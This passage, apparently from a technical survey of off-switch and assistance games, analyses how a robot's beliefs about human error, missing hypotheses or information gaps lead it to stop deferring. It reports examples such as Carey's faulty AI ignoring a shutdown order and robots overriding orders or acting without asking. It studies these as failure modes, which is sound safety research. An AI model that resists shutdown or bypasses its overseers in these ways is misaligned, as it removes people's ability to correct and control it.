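The trouble is that the same calculation lets an overconfident robot treat a competent adult as a toddler. For a normal belief and a noisily rational human, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found exactly where deference ends. The robot defers as long as

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

At the limit itself it is indifferent. With a mean of 1, the same four standard deviations for which the last section calculated Δ with an infallible human give these limits:

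| Standard deviation | Largest β at which the robot defers | Probability, at that β, that she stops an action worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.03% |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 1 in 80 trillion |

Halving the standard deviation cuts the acceptable noise to a quarter, and the corresponding error rate falls much faster. The robot that mistook sixteen copies of one report for independent evidence moved from the second row to the last. On its actual evidence, it should defer to someone who would wrongly stop an action worth 1 about one time in ten, but it defers only to someone who would almost never make that mistake.

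At the other extreme, a robot whose prior has a mean of zero defers to a noisily rational human no matter how noisy her choices are. Its prior favors neither acting nor not acting, so even a weak signal from her helps.

Benavoli and colleagues tested whether these conclusions depend on one formula for human error by trying two others. In the first, random noise disturbs the human's valuation of each option. As in their simulations, a robot with no uncertainty never defers to the human, while an uncertain robot may or may not, depending on the numbers. In the second, the human can't tell two options apart if their values differ by less than a fixed amount, but otherwise chooses correctly. A robot with no uncertainty then avoids deferring only when the options are too close for her to distinguish. When they are further apart, it is indifferent because it knows she will choose correctly. In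 both versions, the human and the robot know the same prior. Benavoli and colleagues leave the effect of changing that prior for future work.

### When the agent misjudges the human

So far the robot has known how often the human errs. It can also be wrong about this, in either direction.

If the robot overestimates how often the human errs, it may stop deferring to someone it should obey. Suppose Alice never makes a mistake but the second Rob thinks she errs 2% of the time. Rob books the hotel without checking with her, although the check is worth 0.5 under its own prior. If she would hate the hotel, the harm is as large as if she had no off switch. Rob also gets no chance to discover that it has misjudged her, because it never hears the refusal she would have given.

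A robot can underrate people without anyone intending it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider people who have to choose between two options they cannot compare, for instance because each is better by a different standard. This happens when companies train chatbots on human ratings and require the raters to pick one of two answers. A person in this position may choose at random and reverse her choice the next time. This looks like error to the robot, and Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot can then fail to defer to her as it would to a fully rational person.

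A small amount of this would affect the second Rob. If 5% of the questions Alice answers are between options she can't compare, and she in effect tosses a coin on those, she will contradict herself on 2.5% of the questions Rob repeats. That is as often as someone who made independent mistakes at a rate of 1.27%. If Rob attributes her contradictions to such mistakes, it puts her error rate just above its 1.2% limit and stops asking, even though she has made no mistakes.

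A robot that overestimates Alice's reliability still asks her, as the last section noted, but it draws the wrong conclusion when she approves something by mistake. Suppose the first Rob, with its range of −40 to 60, believes that Alice never errs, when she actually errs 20% of the time. If she approves the hotel, Rob becomes certain that it is good and expects it to be worth 30. With the correct error rate, Rob would expect about 23 and keep a 14% probability that the hotel is bad.

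The next time Rob considers the same hotel, it assigns zero probability to harm, so Δ is zero and it has no reason to ask. If her approval was a mistake, Rob has permanently ruled out the truth. Overestimating a person's reliability therefore preserves deference in a single round but can remove it in later ones.

Forced choices can mislead this robot too. Benavoli and colleagues show that when people can't notice the difference between two options, making them choose produces some stated preferences that are wrong. A robot that takes every answer as correct learns from these as if they were considered judgements. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that they can't choose, which avoids both problems.

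Neth doubts that designers could keep a robot deferential by building in the belief that people never err, even though overrating people keeps it asking, at least at first. Depending on how the robot is trained, designers may be unable to set that belief. An agent that can't conceive of people giving misleading signals would also do badly at many tasks, such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, so companies would be unlikely to use it for anything important. *The Veto Variable* cites Ryan Carey's finding that a CIRL agent may still resist correction if it starts with mistaken beliefs about how rational people are or what they value.

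### When the human knows less than the AI

An AI can have a reason to bypass a human who reasons perfectly if it has information she lacks. In the original off-switch game, the human knows U exactly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The human and the AI each see part of the situation, and they share a payoff that depends on all of it. Both know the rules and the probabilities, and they follow the pair of strategies with the highest expected payoff.

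In one of their examples, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, which only she knows. The assistant has code that is either legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
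|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user refuses on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and approves on version 2.0, where the average is 2. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the user still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal pair of strategies.

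The user reasons correctly, but her answers about legacy code would be wrong every time. She would refuse it on version 1.0, where it works, and approve it on version 2.0, where it fails. In the earlier formula, a and b are both 1. The assistant's decision is the same whether her wrong answers come from poor judgement or missing information.

The AI can always defer without reducing the expected payoff if the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, even if neither of them knows the full situation. It never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that she knows. Full communication can produce either case, depending on who shares their information. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, it could always ask, and the expected payoff would be 2. If she told the assistant her version instead, it could decide alone and reach the same payoff.

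It would be natural to guess that, between these extremes, an AI defers more as the human learns more. Garber and colleagues refute this with a second example, in which the system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by asking every time. She approves on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an expected payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, she can also approve code B on version 1.1, where it is worth 3. But to do so she has to say yes on 1.1 and no on 1.0, and both answers are wrong for code A. The best plan is now for the assistant to run code A without asking and ask only about code B, so giving the user better information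 makes the assistant defer less. This plan is worth 4/3, while asking every time is worth at most 7/6.

Garber and colleagues explain that new information lets the human and the AI run the code in combinations of cases they could not previously single out, and the best of these may require the AI to ask more or less often. Limited communication can have similar effects. They construct games in which giving the AI one more possible message changes it from always asking to almost never asking, and others in which it asks less because the human can send fewer messages. In some of these games, asking for approval also sends a message, since a human who knows the AI's strategy can infer what it has seen. But the AI can also defer less to a better-informed human who ignores this clue, and giving such a human more information can even lower the payoff.

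In all these games the AI bypasses the human because this raises her expected payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still go wrong, because the payoff function may leave out part of what she cares about. The assistant's beliefs may also be wrong. Suppose that legacy code on version 2.0 destroys the user's data, at a loss of 20, but the assistant still puts the loss at 1. It runs the code without asking, so a user who knows about the danger never gets the chance to refuse. Garber and colleagues don't claim that their examples are typical, and they leave open how often such situations arise in practice.

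Several AIs together can also fail to defer, even when each would defer on its own. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a manager can stop either one. Each agent expects its own campaign to do some good and the other's to do harm. Each would ask the manager first if the other campaign were certain not to run. But when both campaigns could run, an agent that asks gives her the option of running only the other one. As a result, the only stable outcome, where neither agent could do better by changing its own choice, is that both launch without asking. Agrawal and colleagues prove that agents that would defer individually also defer as a group if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, and that even slight departures from this condition can stop them from deferring.

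## Checking that the true goal is among the agent's hypotheses

A robot that starts out too confident, or misjudges how often people err, can still correct itself if it sees enough evidence. But if it gives the human's true goal a probability of zero, Bayes' rule keeps that probability at zero whatever the evidence. The probabilities still have to add up to one, so evidence that should have supported the true goal supports another hypothesis instead. In an assistance game, this is often the hypothesis that the human makes mistakes.

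### Where beliefs settle instead

Suppose an AI proposes the same kind of action three times and the human vetoes it each time. The AI thinks there is a 90% chance that she errs 5% of the time and a 10% chance that she errs 40% of the time, with each error independent of the others. An open-minded AI also starts with a 5% probability that the action is harmful. It has four hypotheses to compare:

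| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of three vetoes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and she errs 5% of the time | 0.045 | 0.857 | 0.0386 |
| Harmful, and she errs 40% of the time | 0.005 | 0.216 | 0.0011 |
| Good, and she errs 5% of the time | 0.855 | 0.000125 | 0.0001 |
| Good, and she errs 40% of the time | 0.095 | 0.064 | 0.0061 |

The two rows in which the action is harmful make up 87% of the total, so three vetoes have raised this AI's probability that the action is harmful from 5% to 87%. A closed-minded AI, which gives harm a probability of zero, can assign probability only to the last two rows, so it ends up about 98% sure that the human is the unreliable type.

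The problem affects other decisions too if the AI assumes she errs at the same rate in all of them. The closed-minded AI expected her to err 8.5% of the time before the three vetoes and expects 39% after them. In the hotel example, a Rob that thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 asks Alice only if it expects her to err less than 31% of the time. A closed-minded Rob would therefore ask her before the vetoes but book without asking afterwards, although nothing is wrong with its beliefs about hotels. The open-minded AI expects an error rate of about 10% after the vetoes, so it would still ask.

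Enough evidence can overcome a tiny prior, as long as it isn't zero. An AI that gave harm one chance in a million would need 14 vetoes in a row to think harm more likely than not. The closed-minded AI gives harm zero probability, so it would never reach that conclusion, however many vetoes it saw.

With more and more evidence, beliefs settle on whichever remaining hypothesis predicts the data least badly. Statisticians measure how badly a hypothesis predicts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

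D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

Here p(x) is the true probability of observation x, q(x) is its probability according to the hypothesis, and the sum runs over all possible observations. D is zero if the hypothesis is exactly right, and large if it gives a low probability to something that happens often. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) traces the general result to a 1966 paper by Berk and works through a case where an agent considers A and B but the truth is C. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a version for very flexible models in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006). Their version assumes that the prior puts enough probability near the closest hypothesis and that the model is not too complex.

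If the action is harmful and the human errs 5% of the time, she vetoes it 95% of the time. For the closed-minded AI, the divergence is 2.65 for the hypothesis that she is reliable and 0.70 for the hypothesis that she is unreliable, so each proposal multiplies the odds that she is unreliable by about seven, on average. The closest hypothesis is the one that best predicts what she does, but it is not necessarily a good guide to action, and here it leads the AI to ignore her.

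More data usually makes up for a poor prior, but not for a model that excludes the truth (Jewson, 2026, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*). The posterior still narrows, but around the wrong value, and its width no longer indicates how large the error is likely to be. This matters for deference because an AI whose hypotheses exclude the human's true goal can reason correctly from its own beliefs and still conclude that it has almost nothing left to learn from the human.

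Jewson reviews a remedy that raises the likelihood to a power below one, so that each observation counts for less. With a power of one half, the closed-minded AI would need six vetoes instead of three to become 98% sure that the human is unreliable. It would still reach that conclusion, because the remedy slows the learning but does not add the missing hypothesis.

An AI with a wrong model can also reach different conclusions depending on what it does. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), a paper on economic agents with wrong models, finds that these agents' beliefs can depend on their own actions even if they never stop experimenting. Suppose the closed-minded AI mixes its harmful proposals with good ones, which the human vetoes 5% of the time. The AI will settle on the belief that she is unreliable if more than about 15% of its proposals are harmful, and that she is reliable otherwise. It could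 therefore trust its supervisor in a test with few harmful proposals, then lose that trust in use if more of its proposals are harmful.

### Orders that no hypothesis can explain

A missing hypothesis can also make an AI disobey the first order it receives. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order in every round and decides whether to follow it. They call this model a supervision POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions with hidden information). Each action has several numerical features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The human knows the weights and gives noisily rational orders. The robot estimates the weights from all her orders so far, then takes the action with the highest estimated reward, even if she has just ordered a different one.

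If the robot's model is right, some disobedience is useful. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that acts on its average estimate of the weights does at least as well, in expectation, as one that always obeys. The first robot always obeys only if the human never makes a mistake. The proof assumes that the robot's posterior is correct, so it doesn't apply if the robot doesn't know about a feature the human cares about.

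In one example, a robot chooses among three actions, each described by two features. The feature values are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the reward is their weighted sum. If the weights don't add up to zero, one of the outer actions has a positive reward, while the middle one has a reward of zero. If the weights add up to zero, all three actions tie. No weights make the middle action the single best choice, so a robot that maximises its estimated reward will not follow an order to take it.

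This is a serious problem if the middle action is to do nothing. Suppose the outer actions are moving a crate left or right and the middle one is leaving it alone. The robot reasons that if moving the crate left is bad, moving it right must be good. The human may not want anyone to touch the crate, but the robot has no feature for that. If it had a third feature that was 1 for both moves and 0 for leaving the crate alone, a negative weight on that feature would explain her order.

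To see how common such problems are, Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten actions, ten features and β set to 2. They drew the weights and features at random and gave the robot too few or too many features. When features were missing, the robot was less obedient than it would have been with the right model, and it could do worse than a robot that obeyed every order. When it had extra features, it was more obedient than with the right model but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. In the long run it did as well as it would have with the right model, because it could learn to give the irrelevant features no weight.

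Part of the difference is geometric. If the robot knows only one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of it can be best, so the robot can obey at most two of the ten possible orders. If it knows nine or more randomly drawn features, each of the ten actions is best for some set of weights, so the robot can interpret any order as a request for the best action.

The simulated robot used no prior and chose the weights that made the human's orders most probable. It obeys a first order whenever some reasonable set of weights would explain it, while a Bayesian robot may disobey if its prior strongly favors weights that conflict with the order. A wrong value of β doesn't change the simulated robot's actions, because it only rescales the estimated weights, but it may change a Bayesian robot's actions. Missing features caused trouble for the simulated robot despite these two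 advantages.

### A reward function with the wrong sign

A programming error can exclude the true goal from the agent's hypotheses, just as a missing feature can. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed a game in which an AI is uncertain about the human's goal, has the correct prior over it, and still ignores her order to shut down.

The goal parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The risky action is slightly better than the safe one if θ is 0 and disastrous if θ is 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, which would make the AI calculate the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. The AI doesn't know that this error is possible.

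| | True value | Value according to the faulty AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, θ = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Risky action, θ = 1 | −50 | 54 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 |

The faulty AI prefers the risky action for either value of θ, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends. There is a 5% chance that the AI is faulty and θ is 1, which causes a loss of 50 and contributes −2.5 to the game's expected value. The human gets 2 if θ is 0, and 1 if θ is 1 and the AI works properly, so the best expected value she can achieve is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 2.5 = −1.05. Without the possibility of a sign error, it would be 1.5.

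Carey then lets the human order a shutdown after the AI has started on the risky course but before the loss occurs. The faulty AI still carries on, because it believes that carrying on is worth either 2 or 54 and that shutting down is worth 0. It assumes that the human gives the best order at least 99% of the time, but no value of θ it considers would make shutting down the best order, so it must interpret her order as one of her rare mistakes.

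Every value the faulty AI considers is positive, so it could, like the office robot, be completely unsure about θ and still have no use for an off switch.

The negative expected value depends on the numbers Carey chose to make the point. If the possible loss were below 29, the game would be worth playing, but the faulty AI would still ignore the shutdown order. The example also doesn't show how often such errors occur. It does show that the earlier theorems don't guarantee a working off switch when the programmers have made a mistake, which is when they most need one. Those theorems assume that the AI has the right reward function and prior. Carey notes that a wrong prior causes the same failure in a slightly modified game, and he argues for a hard-coded shutdown that doesn't rely on the AI's beliefs.

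### Misread corrections and misread choices

Physical robots have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee and learns from a person's pushes. In one case, the person pushes the arm to keep the mug upright, but the robot can only represent preferences about how close the mug is to the table. An ordinary learning method treats each push as information about height, so the robot learns a preference that the person doesn't have, and the arm's path starts to oscillate.

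They observe that such methods infer which hypothesis is right without checking whether any of them is. They instead have the robot estimate the noise in the person's behaviour together with her goal. If some goal explains her pushes well, the robot infers little noise and learns as usual. Otherwise, it infers a lot of noise and learns almost nothing. This reduced the unintended learning about the table, though the robot still had no way to learn that the mug should stay upright.

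The robot's next step should depend on the situation. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with someone might stop and ask what she means, while one carrying out a task near her might discard the correction and continue. Discarding a push is reasonable if the alternative is to learn something false from it. But if she was trying to stop the robot, discarding her push amounts to ignoring the off switch. The closed-minded AI made the same inference when it decided that the human was unreliable. High apparent noise can mean that the person is careless or that the AI lacks the right hypothesis, and the AI can't tell which from the noise estimate alone.

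An AI can also have every relevant goal among its hypotheses and still infer the wrong one because it is mistaken about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because she hasn't noticed a cheaper one. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

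The robot sometimes learns the opposite of the truth. Suppose Alice wants a cheap hotel, but the booking site shows her only two rooms, at $300 and $280, and she takes the one at $280. Rob thinks she was choosing among rooms at $280, $150 and $100. Rob starts with even odds on whether she likes cheap or expensive rooms, assumes that each $100 of price changes a room's value to her by 1, and sets β to 1. It ends up 88% sure that she likes expensive rooms. If Rob had known which rooms she saw, it would have been only 45% sure.

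Freedman and colleagues divided errors about a person's options into five classes and simulated each class 24 times, with people demonstrating routes across a grid that contained lava. They measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the person's real options. The average loss was highest, at 2.06, in the class from the hotel example, where the best option is one that the robot wrongly thinks the person has, and the person has other options that the robot doesn't know about. The next worst class averaged 0.23, and the others averaged roughly zero. A few very bad trials account for most of the 2.06, and the median loss was zero in every class.

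They suggest that designers err on the side of assuming that people have many options. In the hotel example, adding the $300 room to Rob's list helps a little, lowering Rob's confidence that Alice likes expensive rooms from 88% to 81%. If a person does something the robot thought was impossible, the robot has clear evidence that its model is wrong and can switch to a safe default. The harmful errors are harder to catch because the person's choice is on the robot's list and looks like ordinary evidence.

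### Whether a broader prior is the answer

All of these failures begin with something the designer left out, so the obvious fix is to leave nothing out. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised people to give a little probability even to the moon being made of green cheese, since otherwise they could not change their minds even if astronauts came back with samples of it. He named this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. The simulations by Milli and colleagues support this advice, as extra features made the robot more obedient and did no lasting harm.

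Carey accepts that the off-switch theorems would apply to an AI that was uncertain about everything that could matter, but objects that nobody can build one, because Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and all possible values is intractable. Ten features with ten possible weights each give ten billion combinations, and every further feature multiplies that number by ten. For each combination, the AI also has to calculate how likely the person was to do what she did rather than anything else. When Bobu and colleagues' robot learned from demonstrations, they used only three features and a sample of 1,500 trajectories to represent everything a person could have done. Even that kind of calculation was too slow when the robot had to learn from pushes in real time, so they simplified the model further.

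Designers therefore have to approximate, and an approximation that drops unlikely hypotheses sets their probability to zero again. Giving them a very low probability instead may not preserve deference either. If an AI thinks there is one chance in a million that an action would do harm worth 50, asking is worth at most 0.00005. Any realistic demand on the human's time outweighs that, so the AI doesn't ask and never sees the 14 vetoes that would change its mind.

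Gaps in a larger hypothesis space are also harder to notice. Bobu and colleagues warn that a more expressive robot will more often find some goal that fits a person's behaviour fairly well, and will mistake what it can't explain for slight noise. It would need much more varied evidence to discover that no single goal fits everything the person does. Jewson also cautions that even very complex models can be misspecified.

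A broad prior over goals also doesn't correct errors in the rest of the model. Carey imagines an AI whose software treats two different actions as one. Whenever the AI chooses that action, it performs the worse of the two. The human keeps ordering the better one, and the AI predicts her orders perfectly, so it gets no evidence of the mistake. If the better action is to shut down, the AI never shuts down, no matter how many goals its prior includes.

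Recent work tries to find the gaps by asking people. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) relies on the fact that people's demonstrations vary little in the features they are controlling and widely in those they are not. When a feature varies widely, the robot explains in plain language that it is unsure about that feature and requests a demonstration that addresses it. In a simulation and a study with a real robot arm, this recovered people's preferences better than random questions did. A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), uses the same signal to choose which options people should compare, and assumes that the robot already has a list of candidate features. These methods help a robot that has the right feature but doesn't know how much it matters, but they can't measure variation in a feature that the robot doesn't compute.

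Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, let the agent's list of possible goals grow during a conversation. In their open-universe assistance games, a language model proposes new goals in ordinary English, drops those that look unlikely and ranks the rest. A shopping assistant might start with "buy cake ingredients" and later add "no dairy". They tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the candidates were guaranteed to include the right answer, their best method picked it every time. When the language model had to generate the candidates, accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as for simpler methods. The test was small, but it suggests that coming up with the right hypothesis is much harder than recognising it.

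In shopping, household and coding tasks, the full system matched or beat assistants that kept no list of goals, but it needed more computation. Ma and colleagues do not claim that its beliefs converge on the right goals. Their scores measure how well it helps people, so they do not show whether it would accept a shutdown.

Some people's choices may also not follow from any stable utility function. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that an assistance game can express uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. If she has none, every hypothesis in the prior is wrong, and adding more utility functions won't help. The AI will still settle on the hypothesis that best predicts her behaviour and treat the rest of her behaviour as error.

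## Checking whether behaviour can reveal what people want

An AI that has a person's true goal among its hypotheses still has to decide which of her actions express that goal and which are mistakes. If it starts with only weak assumptions about her goals and mistakes, it can't learn the rest by watching her, because very different combinations of the two produce exactly the same behaviour.

### One refusal, many explanations

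Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour, so it contains all her rationality and all her biases. An AI that watches her for long enough can learn her policy, p(R), which is what she does in every situation. It then has to infer both p and R from that policy, which is like trying to find two numbers from only their product.

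Suppose Alice refuses a hotel booking that Rob has proposed. Many pairs of planner and reward fit, including these:

| How Alice chooses | What the booking is worth to her |
|---|---|
| She picks the better option | Less than zero |
| She picks the worse option | More than zero |
| She judges cheap hotels well and expensive ones badly | More than zero, if this one is expensive |
| She refuses whatever Rob proposes | Anything |

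In an example with only the first two planners, Rob starts with even odds on whether Alice would like the hotel. He thinks there is a 90% chance that she is rational and always picks the better option, and a 10% chance that she is anti-rational and always picks the worse one. After she refuses the booking, Rob is 90% sure that she dislikes the hotel, which is the same as his prior belief that she is rational. If she refuses the same booking a hundred times, he is still 90% sure, because a rational Alice who dislikes the hotel and an anti-rational Alice who likes it would both refuse every time.

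Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour anyway. An AI can resolve some other ambiguities about a person's reward function by watching her in many environments, but this one remains even if the AI knows what she would do in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the AI's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

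Alice's refusal is a reason to stop if she picks the better option, but a reason to go ahead if she is anti-rational and picks the worse one. A small chance that she is anti-rational therefore has the same effect as a small error rate, and can be enough to stop a confident robot from asking her.

Nobody picks the worse option every time, so a designer can reasonably leave that planner out. A poker example in the same paper is harder to dismiss. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet instead of folding. She may want to win money and have worked out the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his manner that he has the tens. Her call is rational either way, even though the two goals are opposites.

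We could probably find out which it was by watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we already assume a great deal about how people think when we interpret such evidence.

### Why simplicity does not help

When several explanations fit equally well, the usual advice is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. They find three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

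- Alice wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- Alice wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and succeeds.
- Alice wants to avoid doing what she does at each moment, and always fails.

Each of these explanations needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code. Every other explanation must also contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter. Favouring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite, because putting a minus sign in front of the reward and another in the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program.

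The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. To include this bias in a model of Alice, we would have to judge what she would have paid without it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this part of the argument but do not prove it. Their other results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation was the shortest, though they would already have to know that explanation.

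People judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. An AI needs some too, and in an assistance game they have to come from the prior or the human model. The designer must therefore supply part of one before behaviour can be evidence about the other.

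### The easy goal inference problem

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a simplified version of the problem, which he called the easy goal inference problem. An AI has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano wrote that even this version was far from solved.

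Better prediction doesn't solve the problem, because the table already predicts her perfectly. An AI that relied on the table alone could only imitate her. To do better than she does, it must identify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, so Christiano treats the model of her mistakes as the main part of the problem. He accepts that a simple model of mistakes is good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company.

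In a post about misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans add that machine learning is good at predicting what it can observe but offers less assurance about hidden quantities such as preferences. They also worry about AIs that have only short-term data on each person. An AI that watched Alice study every evening for a week might conclude that she enjoys studying, when her goal is to pass an exam next month.

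### How much a small error matters

No human model will be perfect, so designers need to know whether a nearly correct model leads the AI to infer a nearly correct goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that in the worst case it does not. In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, determines whether she prefers low or high numbers. The AI assumes that she is noisily rational. In fact, people with θ near 0 also hugely overvalue a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is narrow enough, they almost never choose a number in it, so the AI's model is almost exactly right. But if the AI's only observation is a choice of 1, it infers that θ is near 1 when it is really near 0.

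Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to sit exactly where the AI happens to look. They also prove a more hopeful result:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence of the human model from the person

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the last section, averaged over the situations she gets into. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards by at least c everywhere as θ changes. So once an increase in θ has made an action less likely, a further increase can't make it more likely again.

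The error bound depends heavily on c. If the divergence is 0.01 and c is 0.5, the average squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to an error in θ of about 0.2. If c is 0.01, the bound is 2, which is no help when θ lies between 0 and 1. Some ordinary problems don't meet the condition. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up is the best action when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. They also assume that only one value of θ best explains the behaviour, which excludes the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

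The researchers tested the result with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then gradually shifted the AI's model of the human from near-perfect play towards this imitation. As they did so, the AI's estimate of where the players were trying to land became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging, but the AI had to infer only the pad's position, and the researchers knew the players' goal when they built the model of their mistakes.

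Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that a wrong model of a bias does much more damage to inferences about what a person wants than the bias itself. One simulated person looks only a few steps ahead, so she walks to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. An AI that assumes she is noisily rational concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in an AI's model of human behaviour would still let it learn the right reward function, or an equivalent one, from unlimited data. If the AI assumes that people always act optimally, it can't tolerate any error. If it assumes noisy rationality, it can have the wrong value of β and still rank every policy correctly. It can even have the wrong pattern of noise and still find the best policy, as long as people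 take every action sometimes and the best ones most often. This tolerance is less useful for deference, because β determines how confident the AI becomes when data are limited, and always affects how reliable the AI expects the next answer to be.

None of the standard models is robust to an error in the discount factor or in the AI's picture of how actions lead to outcomes. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured how far the inferred reward function can be from the true one. The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and almost all pairs are close to 0.5. Skalse and Abate prove that even the slightest error in the discount factor can produce a distance of about 0.5 or more, so the AI may end up with a reward function that has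 almost nothing to do with the true one.

For example, suppose Alice can walk from A to C directly or through B. Her discount factor is 0.9, and going through B is worth 1 more to her than going directly. Rob assumes a discount factor of 0.91 and looks for rewards that would make the detour worth 1. A reward of 1 for the first step and 0 for the second fits, but so does −181 for the first and 200 for the second, because −181 + 0.91 × 200 = 1. With Alice's real discount factor, the second pair adds up to −181 + 0.9 × 200 = −1, which implies that she should avoid the detour she prefers. The same reversal can happen with a smaller error in the discount factor, but the two rewards have to be larger in magnitude.

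*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard theorem that behaviour can't rule out offsetting rewards like these, even with a correct model of the human. This ambiguity does no harm if the AI has the right discount factor and plans for the same environment, because the offsets then cancel out.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case analysis, in which a single bad pair of reward functions is enough. A prior that made −181 and 200 very unlikely would solve Rob's problem. But Rob would then be relying on the prior to distinguish between explanations that fit Alice's behaviour equally well, and the prior would have to give some probability to her true reward.

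Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring errors by the distance between parameters. If one Alice values a hotel at 0.01 and another at −0.01, their parameters are almost the same, but they want opposite things. With β at 1, the first would approve the booking 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. Skalse and Abate concede that values so close to zero are not very worrying in themselves, but adding offsetting rewards creates the same problem for reward functions of any size.

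### Working or teaching

The office robot had to assume either that the person it watched was working or that she was teaching, and either assumption can be wrong. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person literal if she simply pursues her goal and pedagogic if she chooses actions that reveal it. They call a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes it is watching.

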